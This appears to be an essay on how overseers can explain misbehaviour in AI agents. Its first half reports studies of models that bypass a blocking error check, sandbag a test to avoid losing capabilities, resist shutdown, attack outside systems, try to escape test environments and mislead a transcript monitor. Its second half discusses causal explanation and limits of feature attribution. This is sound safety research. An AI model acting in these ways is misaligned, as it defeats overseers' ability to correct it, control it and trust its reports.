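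In one of the environments, the model Kimi K2 Thinking has to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save its changes. The library is already full of errors, so the new check blocks the save. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, often after writing that fixing them would be a lot of work. If effort was the reason, the model should have bypassed the check less often when the library had fewer errors, and the rate did fall smoothly as the errors decreased. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation to it from the outside, but it never did.

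The laziness seems to be real. It is less clear whether Kimi knew it was defying the user. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that a model with something to hide would more often choose to show less after cheating. They found no such difference, but acknowledged that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

The same project found that reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) was strategic in the most capable models but not in weaker ones. Another of its environments was a variant of a maths test discussed below. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, applied similar methods to models that blew the whistle, concealed a sabotaged test, cheated at a guessing game or underperformed on purpose. In the whistleblowing case, Kimi K2.5 was improving a funding pitch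 when it came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. It disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35 per cent, a much larger drop than any other single change produced. But when the researchers made the model justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law more often than ethics. As with Mythos 5, its stated reasons were a poor guide to what affected its behaviour.

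### Defiance or confusion

Investigators can disagree about what even a clean experiment shows. Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that firmer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning models but did not end it.

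Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models couldn't tell which instruction took priority. In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they describe a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they warned the model of the shutdown and told it to comply, it did so immediately in 84 per cent of episodes. In the others, it wrote about needing to finish the task or save its progress. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took precedence over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 episodes, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied whenever the shutdown came after the task was finished.

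The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance, and that this environment could provide little evidence about any drive to survive. One commenter objected that a model can obey a firm order and still have worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. That reasoning applies to almost any goal, and nobody can forbid every harmful action that might follow from it. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and describes them as subverting the shutdown to complete the task. People therefore broadly agree about the purpose of the resistance, but disagree about what it implies for more capable models with longer tasks.

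The dispute about o3 concerns a maths test whose documentation said that a model scoring above 50 per cent in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its knowledge of the subject removed. Both o3 and DeepSeek R1 sometimes underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. R1 often wrote that the user seemed to want a low score. When the researchers edited the materials to remove this impression, without ordering the models to do well, sandbagging fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent of runs in R1 and from 31.6 per cent to zero in o3. They wrote that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all the sandbagging in both models.

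A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3, disagreed. The study had varied the consequences of a high score. When the only consequence was a loss of points or a spreadsheet update, o3 did not sandbag significantly. It did when high scores threatened its deployment or capabilities, including under several prompts that never mentioned deployment. A model that had simply mistaken the documentation for an instruction to do badly should have done badly in all these cases. One of the post's authors accepted that the additional data answered his objection and that the post had overstated its conclusion about o3, but he still defended the edits as evidence.

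The critic seems to me to have had the better experiment, though not a decisive one.

Some rewording of the prompt will stop almost any misbehaviour, whatever caused it, so stopping it this way is weak evidence about the cause. Varying the consequences distinguishes the two hypotheses because they predict different results.

### Five kinds of question

The investigators in these cases kept needing answers to the same few questions. The division into five is this reference's own, and none of the investigators used it.

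| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| Is anything wrong with this model? | Yes or no, with known rates of false alarms and misses |
| What sets the behaviour off? | A comparison of how often it happens with and without some condition |
| What was the action for? | An aim, and an understanding of the situation, that predict what the model does in new cases |
| Would it recur elsewhere or unobserved? | A rate over a stated range of situations |
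| What change would remove it? | A specific change, with its measured effect and its costs |

Overseers checking whether anything is wrong often don't know what to look for. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the break-ins, because the company had never tested an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Its first search of the transcripts missed the fourth incident. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. Error rates are hard to establish when nobody knows how many faults exist, which is one reason *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models built with hidden behaviours for auditors to find.

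Models that did much the same thing can have different triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real. Adding a registration record that made the company look more real barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's systems (67 per cent of continuations, compared with 69 per cent before). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a forceful message from the operator reduced it to zero. The attack depended on the absence of a clear sign that it was unauthorised. These results are answers to what-if questions, which the theory of interventions makes precise.

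Testing one condition at a time can miss a trigger. In the funding-pitch case, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the whistleblowing rate only from 65 to 59 per cent. After the researchers removed several stronger influences, the same change lowered it from 19 to 3 per cent.

An overseer who knows what triggered an action still needs to know what the action was for. The third Claude model in the July report, an internal research model, had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic reran the episode with a command that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. This suggests that it had attacked other systems to continue a task it saw no way to abandon, and had no separate interest in them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation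 as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts, without assuming that models have motives like ours.

An answer also has to cover what the model understood. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for misaligned agents, checks whether an agent's reasoning shows awareness that it had an opportunity to misbehave, since agents sometimes act with no apparent grasp of the situation. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers ambiguity a reasonable explanation if clearer instructions stop an unsanctioned action, and misalignment more likely if the action becomes more common when the model's goals conflict with those of its operators. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that conflicts and threats increased unsanctioned behaviour. But UK AISI reports that such strategic factors matter about as much as non-strategic ones, like the wording of instructions, so a single investigation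 may well find both.

To find out whether the behaviour would recur, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Mythos 5 also tried to get out of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks, so the problem wasn't confined to hacking exercises. But the newer models did severe harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. It is also hard to learn how a model behaves when unobserved. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

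Fixing a problem doesn't always require a full explanation of its cause. Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspected that leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training had contributed. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and there had been weak evidence that they made models lazy. A version later trained with a wider set of such exercises had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

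### Whether detection is enough

The sceptic who thinks a warning is enough could accept all this and still say an overseer needs only the first of these answers. Explanations take time, and the argument over o3 shows that experts may not agree on them. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in these incidents. Nobody should let an attack continue while investigators work out its purpose. Forensics also depends on detection, since investigators can't follow up a flood of false alarms.

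The sceptic is right about the decision to interrupt a run, but not about the decisions that follow. By the end of July, Anthropic had detected the three main incidents, and its response focused on isolating and monitoring test environments, although it also planned more training. The September findings gave the company reason to test models specifically for biased reasoning and to expand the training that reduces it. A company that stopped at detection would have fixed the network connection but kept a model prone to the same behaviour elsewhere.

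Detection can depend on explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. But removing the reasoning wouldn't always help, since the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it had done. To decide which monitor to trust, an overseer has to know something about how the model's reasoning relates to its actions.

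Premise 1 therefore holds for overseers who must choose a remedy or decide whether to keep using a model, but only partly for those who operate the alarm.

Both groups currently rely on written reasoning, but future models may reason less openly, or in a form that nobody can read. Anthropic notes that models don't write down everything they are thinking. Even so, its researchers trusted the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions more than their other methods, because they had the most experience interpreting them. They found the tools for looking inside a model harder to interpret with confidence.

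Such a change would hurt forensics more than monitoring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that investigators read a model's reasoning to find out which questions to ask, so even a monitor that answered every yes-or-no question about the model correctly would not be enough. Without that reasoning, investigators would need another source of hypotheses. Attribution scores could suggest some even if they answered none of the five questions, much as the heatmap of the knee X-ray gave the engineer a reason to paint out the tags.

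## Causal explanation and the question of what would have happened otherwise

Anthropic's researchers edited transcripts to see whether Mythos 5 would still attack. James Woodward holds that we explain something by giving a generalisation that we can use to answer questions like this, about what would have happened if something had been different. If attribution scores supply such a generalisation, premise 3 is false.

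### Woodward's account

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies Woodward's definition to machine learning. Suppose somebody wants to know why a variable *Y* has the value *y*. An explanation consists of a generalisation that relates changes in another variable *X* to changes in *Y*, together with the fact that *X* has the value *x*. It has to meet three conditions:

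1. The generalisation and the stated facts are true, or approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, *Y* takes the value *y* when an intervention sets *X* to *x*.
3. There is some other value of *X* for which the generalisation correctly gives a different value of *Y*.

Buijsman's example is a baseball that breaks a window. Glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and this ball was going faster than that. The generalisation covers both the throw that broke the window and a slower one that would have left it intact.

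An intervention on *X* has to override whatever normally determines *X*, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be independent of *Y*'s other causes. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the barometer. No storm follows, so the barometer doesn't explain storms. Painting out the hospital tag on an X-ray is an intervention on the tag, provided the rest of the image stays the same. If the paint also covers a finger bone, or looks so odd that the network reacts to the paint itself, the change affects the output by another route, so the test no longer isolates the tag's effect.

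For the bone-age network, the generalisation might be that it predicts "pre-puberty" whenever the tag is present and otherwise relies on the bones. The researchers who planted the tag tested the first part by adding the tag to other X-rays.

The definition is easy to meet, since it allows some error and requires only one correct alternative. Buijsman therefore adds standards for better and worse explanations, one of which is abstraction. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the card was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the card was scarlet", since it also covers the other shades. A list of bright pixels is similarly specific, because it covers only one image, whereas "the network reacts to the tag" covers tags in any corner of any X-ray.

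Some researchers would accept a single alternative case without a generalisation, such as "had your income been higher, the bank would have approved the loan". Buijsman thinks such statements explain only because the listener fills in the missing rule. If the Earth had been massive enough, a ball that broke a window would have dropped to the ground first, but this explains very little to someone who doesn't know about gravity. He cites a user study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people who saw two alternative cases for each decision were no better at identifying the deciding factor, or at predicting what the system would do, than people who saw no explanation. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting. This supports Buijsman only in part, since a generalisation ought to help with prediction most of all. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected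 that their rules were too narrow because each one covered a single decision.

### Whether a heatmap contains a generalisation

Buijsman concludes that heatmaps are not explanations, because they show which pixels matter but not how the output depends on them. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives an example. A heatmap may highlight the T-wave, a bump in the trace after each heartbeat. The network could be responding to the bump's height, its shape, or its distance from an earlier part of the trace. Each possibility implies something different about how the output would change if the trace changed, and the heatmap is compatible with all of them.

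Buijsman still thinks heatmaps are valuable. If a network meant to find tanks turns out to depend on the sky, people can see that something is wrong without a proper explanation. Heatmaps can also suggest a generalisation. For one network, they consistently highlighted fingers when it identified a tench, a kind of fish. Anglers prize the tench, so most photographs show someone holding one. A person can work out the rule by combining the heatmaps with this knowledge about anglers, which the heatmaps don't supply.

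His verdict seems too strict for at least one method. A signed gradient amounts to the generalisation that if a pixel changes slightly, the category's score changes by the gradient times the size of the change. This is approximately true, and wherever the gradient isn't zero, it gives a different score for a different pixel value. It therefore meets Woodward's three conditions for explaining the score. It doesn't explain why the network answered "pre-puberty", because that requires a case with a different answer, and slight changes usually leave the answer the same. Software also tends to discard the rule when it draws the heatmap, because it drops the signs and rescales the numbers.

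*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) uses the same definition but is much more favourable to attribution. Watson imagines a model that unexpectedly diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. If lowering Jack's recorded heart rate and changing nothing else makes the model drop the diagnosis, then his heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction. Watson thinks attribution methods are meant to measure the same kind of responsibility. Heart rate may get the highest score because it has the greatest causal effect on the output.

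He also points out that causal questions are unusually easy to settle for a model. Nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but anyone with access to a model can run it on both versions of an input. This requires that the model stays the same between runs, its outputs aren't random, and it costs little to run. Language-model agents usually fail the second requirement because their word choice is partly random, so investigators have to compare rates over many runs.

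Watson separates questions about the model from questions about the world. A model for pneumonia patients at a New York hospital predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma is dangerous for these patients, but doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Having asthma therefore caused the model to predict a lower risk, even though asthma itself did not make patients safer. Watson considers LIME and the original version of SHAP suitable for auditing a model because they treat the features as independent and so measure what the model does with each one. Learning about the disease requires methods that account for how features occur together in real patients.

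The distinction answers a common complaint, made in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, that many popular methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. The best model for estimating the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. The noise reading has no association with the signal, but raising it by 1 lowers the model's output by 1. An overseer's questions are about the model, so the noise reading should get a non-zero score.

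Watson's view depends on inferring from a feature's score how the output would change if the feature changed, and he doesn't defend this inference at length. *How can we trust opaque systems?* is more cautious about SHAP. It holds that SHAP's changes to the input don't generally establish causal relations for the user, although they can identify possible ones for an experiment to confirm.

### Models as mathematical objects

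Buijsman later gave up the word "causal" in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, and functions don't cause anything. The chip that runs the model contains causes and effects, but the same model could run on a different chip. If a hardware fault produced the wrong output, we would blame the computer rather than revise our view of the model. So in his view we want to explain an abstract specification, and explanations of it resemble explanations in mathematics more than explanations of physical events such as a window breaking.

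Most of Woodward's account still applies after this change. Researchers can set an input to a new value, keep everything else the same, and see what the output would be. Buijsman goes through Woodward's conditions on interventions and finds that a change to a model's input or training data can meet them all once the word "cause" is removed.

Buijsman finds it harder to account for the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, although trigonometry can derive either from the other. Causation normally supplies the direction. If a model is only a function, it isn't obvious why its input should explain its output and not the reverse. Software can find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, so what-if statements about models can go in either direction. Buijsman answers that a program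 has an order of execution. Any computer running the model computes the output from the input, and changing the output by hand leaves the input as it was.

But order of execution matters because of what happens when a computer runs the program, and Buijsman accepts that the causal links there can supply the direction. *How can we trust opaque systems?* allows dependence in models to be described as either causal or non-causal. Some philosophers treat it as causal because a model must run on a physical machine, but it would be strange to say that changing an assumption causes a conclusion to change.

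Whether an explanation is called causal makes little difference to an overseer. An agent that uploads a malicious package has done something physical either way, and investigators would edit the same transcripts. Calling the explanation non-causal doesn't help defenders of heatmaps either, because a non-causal explanation still has to show how the output depends on the input.

Buijsman adds a kind of explanation that the causal account tends to leave out, in which a mathematical constraint explains why nobody manages to do something. For example, three common definitions of fairness between groups can't all hold at once except in special cases, which explains why engineers who satisfy one keep violating another.

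### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a constraint of this sort applies to attribution scores from every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

A person wants to know how a model behaves near a particular input *x*, for example whether raising one feature a little would raise the output. She uses the attribution scores for *x* to answer yes or no, by whatever procedure she likes. The procedure's sensitivity is the probability that it gives "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it gives "no" when the true answer is no. Both are worst-case figures, each the lowest probability over all the models she might be facing.

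Somebody who ignored the scores and said yes 70 per cent of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing always gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem states that no procedure using only complete and linear scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The result holds only if the class of models is rich enough that a model can behave one way near *x* and be adjusted freely elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition easily because they can approximate almost any function. The baseline must also include inputs outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. It usually does, because a black image or an average over other patients is far from *x*.

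The idea of the proof is to find two models that behave in opposite ways near *x* but have identical scores. Consider models that depend on only one feature, through some function *g*. Linearity and completeness together give every other feature a score of zero. Completeness then leaves only one possible score for the remaining feature:

score of feature *i* = *g*(*xᵢ*) − average of *g* over the baseline

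The formula uses only the value of *g* at a single point near the input and its average over the baseline, not whether *g* is rising or falling at *xᵢ*. One function can therefore rise at *xᵢ* and another fall there, with the same value at that point. Changing one of them well away from *xᵢ* can make their averages over the baseline match, so that the two models have the same scores for every feature. Any procedure the person uses then gives "yes" with the same probability for both. If that probability is *p*, her sensitivity is at most *p* and her specificity is at most 1 − *p*, which is the theorem.

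Real models depend on more than one feature, but the proof only needs the class to contain such a pair, because the person doesn't know which model she has. Similar arguments apply to whether a model uses a spurious signal and to how someone could change their own data to get a different decision (algorithmic recourse).

### A worked example

Take a model with one input:

*f*(*x*) = 2*x*² − *x*

The actual input is *x* = 1, where the output is 1. Let the baseline be two inputs, 0.866 and −0.866, with equal weight. The square of 0.866 is 0.75, so 2*x*² is 1.5 at both points. The −*x* terms cancel, so the average baseline output is 1.5. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the actual output and this average, so the only feature gets a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

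Many people would read a negative score as meaning that the feature pushes the output down, and would expect that raising it further would lower the output further. In fact the slope at *x* = 1 is 4*x* − 1 = 3, so raising the feature raises the output. A straight line with a slope of −0.5 gets exactly the same score:

| | 2*x*² − *x* | 1.5 − 0.5*x* |
|---|---|---|
| Output at *x* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average output over the baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 |
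| Attribution score | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope at *x* = 1 | +3 | −0.5 |
| Output at *x* = 1.1 | 1.32 | 0.95 |

The score correctly describes both models, since each gives an output half a point below its average over the baseline. But it doesn't show what happens at 1.1.

The example belongs to a family of models, *axⁿ* − *x*, that Bilodeau and colleagues analyse. For *n* = 2 and this baseline, the score is 0.25*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1, so their signs disagree when *a* is between ½ and 4. At *a* = 4 the score is zero but the slope is 7, so a heatmap would not highlight the feature even though the output responds strongly to it.

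If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, it falls between ½ and 4 about 31 per cent of the time, so the sign of the score is right about 69 per cent of the time. Answering "down" every time would be about as accurate, because the score is negative whenever *a* is below 4, which is practically always.

Shapley values on more than one feature behave in the same way. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂² for a person with features (16, 4). The slope for the second feature is −8. If the second feature is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of its square is 13 and its Shapley value is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The Shapley value changes because the other people in the data are different, while the model, the person and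 the effect of changing the feature stay the same.

Researchers still read the sign of an attribution score as the direction of a feature's effect. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), for example, uses SHAP on a model that rates job advertisements for indicators of labour exploitation, and takes a score's sign to show whether a feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk. This reading is correct for a feature that is either present or absent in a model that adds up separate contributions, but it can fail when features interact.

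Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.5 to an advertisement that mentions neither free housing nor urgent hiring, 0.2 if it mentions only housing, 0.6 if it mentions only urgency, and 0.7 if it mentions both. With the advertisement that mentions neither as the baseline, the Shapley value of housing in the advertisement that mentions both is −0.1, the average of its effect without urgency (−0.3) and its effect with urgency (+0.1). Deleting the mention of housing from this advertisement would lower its risk from 0.7 to 0.6, even though the negative Shapley value suggests that the mention makes it look safer.

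### Trained networks

The proof uses models chosen to defeat the method, and ordinary training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained in the ordinary way on eight tabular and image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset so that the results wouldn't depend on a single training run. Complete and linear methods could fail to beat guessing on these networks too. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to specially chosen models, but the experiments don't establish how often attribution would mislead somebody investigating a large language model.

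A different problem is that retraining a network can change its heatmaps. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained on the same electrocardiograms from different random starting points were all accurate, but the correlation between their heatmaps averaged only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the trace should matter, it was 0.57. The study treats this as a failure of the heatmap methods, on the principle that equivalent networks should get equivalent heatmaps. But equally accurate networks needn't be equivalent, and some of the heatmaps may differ because the networks rely on different parts of the trace. In that case, an overseer can use a heatmap as evidence about the current network but not about its next version.

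*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit, with a proof checked by computer in Lean. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. The paper wrongly describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, though several methods have both.

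### Replies to the theorem

The theorem is a worst-case result, so heatmaps may still succeed in ordinary cases. The same scores can be informative to someone who knows something about the model. In the family *ax*² − *x*, the score is 0.25*a* − 1, so someone who knew her model belonged to this family could calculate *a* from a score of −0.5 and get the slope exactly right. An overseer of a neural network has no such knowledge, so the theorem applies. Scores are also more reliable for nearly linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* showed that, for these models, complete and linear scores stay close to gradient times input.

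How reassuring this is depends on who built the model. An engineer looking for accidental faults can reasonably hope that her network isn't a worst case, but someone checking a model whose developer may want to hide something can't. Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation among the known ways attributions fail. The proof shows how such manipulation could work, since a change to the model's behaviour far from *x* can alter the score at *x* without altering what the model does there.

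Making the scores depend only on behaviour near the input may not repair them, because *Feature Attribution from First Principles* finds that local versions of the usual requirements contradict one another. A contradiction could arise, for instance, when a network's output is flat around *x* but lower at the baseline. If features with no effect near *x* must get zero, every score is zero. But completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the outputs at *x* and at the baseline, which isn't zero.

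Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they correctly predict the effect of very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this advantage disappears as the changes get larger. Two models can have the same slope at *x* but curve in opposite directions away from it. In the worked example, the slope of 3 correctly predicts that lowering *x* slightly lowers the output, but lowering *x* from 1 to −1 raises the output from 1 to 3. Overseers mostly ask about large changes, such as whether the network would give the same answer without the tag, or whether an agent would have stopped if it had been told that the server was real.

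Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again. Once someone has stated exactly what she wants to know, repeated evaluations can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods. To find out what *f* does when *x* rises to 1.1, she can compute *f*(1.1). To find out whether any of a range of changes would alter the answer, she can try some at random. If 5 per cent of the changes in the range would alter it, the probability that 59 random tries all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. This takes little computation by the standards of the field, since integrated gradients can need more than 59 calculations for one heatmap.

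Direct queries work less well when nobody knows which change to try. Arora and colleagues note that testing a model's components one at a time takes a separate run for each, and that a complete account of how *n* components interact would take 2*ⁿ* runs. A defender of attribution scores can say that they narrow the search. The theorem rules out any guarantee that the highest-scoring features are the right ones to test, but a list of candidates that takes little compute to produce can still be useful.

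Deletion, which covers a patch and reruns the model, is the clearest exception to premise 3. Its score directly measures what would have happened if that patch of one input had been covered. Repeating this over many X-rays with and without the tag gives the kind of comparison an overseer wants when she asks what triggers a behaviour. Some would call this an experiment rather than an attribution method, but premise 3 is too broad either way. The theorem supports a narrower version, that complete and linear scores don't by themselves answer what-if questions about a model whose general shape is unknown.

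More recent methods are designed to avoid the theorem. Arora and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns an order of importance for a model's internal components. Only the order matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and the scores needn't sum to any particular value. Linearity also fails. A component on its own always keeps its starting score of zero, so linearity would force every score to be zero.

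These facts put the method outside the theorem, but they are not a strong defence. Subtracting the average score from a set of integrated gradients would make them incomplete too, yet the new scores would contain no information that the old ones lacked, so they couldn't support better answers. Arora and colleagues put more weight on a better argument, which is that their method lets the user state a task and then optimises the scores for that task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. The scores are then only as useful as the task the user chose, and experiments are needed to find out whether they succeed at it.

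Some difficulties remain even when the task is stated. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) considers people who want to change a decision by making limited changes to their own data. It proves that no attribution method can always point to a change that works and also vary smoothly from one input to the next. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose score is at least 1 or at most −1, and an applicant can move by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 has to move up and an applicant at −0.1 has to move down, so useful advice must switch suddenly somewhere between two nearly identical people. The result applies to LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and to explanations that consist of an alternative input. Returning several attributions at once is one way around this, since an applicant at 0 would then learn about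 both routes.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) compares the model's outputs on two specific inputs, the actual one and an alternative the user chooses, instead of comparing a prediction with an average over background data. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the features that changed. In the worked example, with 1.1 as the alternative, the single feature would get 1.32 − 1 = +0.32, which has the right sign. The total is now the answer to a what-if question, but it comes from running the model on the alternative input. With several features, the scores divide that total among them, and the division may change if the user picks another alternative.

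## Contrastive explanation and the choice of comparison

Aumann-SHAP requires the user to choose the alternative input before it computes any scores. On the contrastive account of explanation, every why-question requires a similar choice. Someone who asks why an agent disabled a monitor may want to know why it did that instead of asking permission, or why it disabled the monitor on this task but not on the last one, and the two answers may have nothing in common.

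### Facts and foils

van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, divides a why-question into a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact that needs explaining. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives, none of which happened. The relevance relation fixes what sort of reason counts as an answer, such as a preceding event or a motive. We might ask what circumstances led Adam to eat the apple rather than the pear, and the answer could be that Eve offered him an apple. We might also ask what motive he had for eating it rather than refusing it, which is a different question about the same bite.

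The causes that explain a fact depend on the alternative it is compared with, called the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea, which would also have quenched it.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* proposes a condition that accounts for this. A cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if the cause is in the history of the fact and nothing corresponding is in the history of the foil. A drought can explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, when it rained, but it can't explain why India has a famine and other countries with droughts don't. The Indian government's failure to store food might explain that, if the other governments had stored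 some.

Lipton thinks comparing India with other countries is a substitute for the ideal comparison, between India this year and India this year without the famine. Nobody can observe the second case, so we look for the most similar real one. With a model, as Watson noted, researchers can run both versions of the input.

Miller brought this work into AI research and considers it one of the most important findings in the literature he surveyed. *Explainable AI* (2017) makes the strong claim that all why-questions are contrastive, even when nobody mentions a foil. It also points out a practical advantage of contrastive questions. Whoever answers one only has to know how the two cases differ, and can ignore every cause they share.

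Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke shows why the choice of comparison matters for repairs. A complete list of the causes of the smoke would include many things that also make the car run, and removing one of those might stop the engine. The driver is better off asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally. An overseer who wants to remove a behaviour without ruining the model is in a similar position.

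Räz denies that all explanations are contrastive. If a bank scores applicants with a simple formula, it can fully answer "why did I get this prediction?" by showing the applicant the formula, without mentioning an alternative. He also warns that a foil can exclude what needs explaining. An applicant who asks which changes to her data would have got her the loan takes the bank's model for granted, and she may have been better off asking why the bank uses that model rather than another.

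I think Räz is right, but his examples don't support the case for heatmaps. A heatmap of a large network isn't a formula that a reader can understand as a whole, and most of the overseer's five questions name or imply an alternative. His warning about foils does apply to heatmaps, because many of them contain a foil that the viewer didn't choose.

### The baseline as a hidden foil

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both measure contribution from a baseline, and the baseline works as a foil. For *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gave the scores (3, 3). Suppose the baseline is (2, 0) instead. The line from baseline to input now passes through the points (2, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives:

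score of *x*₁ = (2 − 2) × average of 3α = 0

score of *x*₂ = (3 − 0) × 2 = 6

The Shapley values are also (0, 6). The first feature's score is now 0, although the model and the input have not changed and setting *x*₁ to zero would still reduce the output to 0.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Scores for (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 6) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | (6, 0) |
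| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 3) |

The first three baselines all give an output of 0, so their scores divide up the same difference, between the actual output of 6 and the baseline output of 0. The scores disagree because the baselines reach 0 with different input values. With the baseline (2, 0), the first input is 2 in both the fact and the foil, so by Lipton's condition it can't explain the contrast. Its score of zero is correct for this contrast, but a viewer who doesn't know the baseline will probably take it to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

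The same thing could happen with the hand X-rays. Suppose an engineer uses the average of the pre-puberty training images as her baseline, and all of them have the "MGH" tag in the same place. The tag's pixels are then identical in the X-ray and the baseline, so they score zero even if the network relies only on the tag. If she instead uses the same X-ray without its tag as the baseline, every other pixel scores zero and the tag gets the entire difference in the network's output. The second baseline is a good choice if she already suspects the tag, but otherwise she has no reason to pick it.

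Other methods also use foils, such as the grey square in deletion or the averaged patch in LIME. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less arbitrary one. It compares the probability of a response given the whole prompt with its probability when one token is left unspecified and could be any token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the actual token made the response much more likely than an unspecified token would have. This avoids an odd replacement like an embedding of zeros, but the score averages over all possible replacements, while an overseer may care about a specific one, such as "may" in place of "must".

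A heatmap also cannot show what is missing from the input. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because its prompt contained no clear notice that access was forbidden. Any prompt lacks indefinitely many sentences, so it isn't obvious which absences belong in an explanation. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, argue that an amended version of Lipton's condition identifies the ones that do. For Opus 4.7, the comparison was a run with the notice added, which singles out the notice from the other sentences the prompt lacked.

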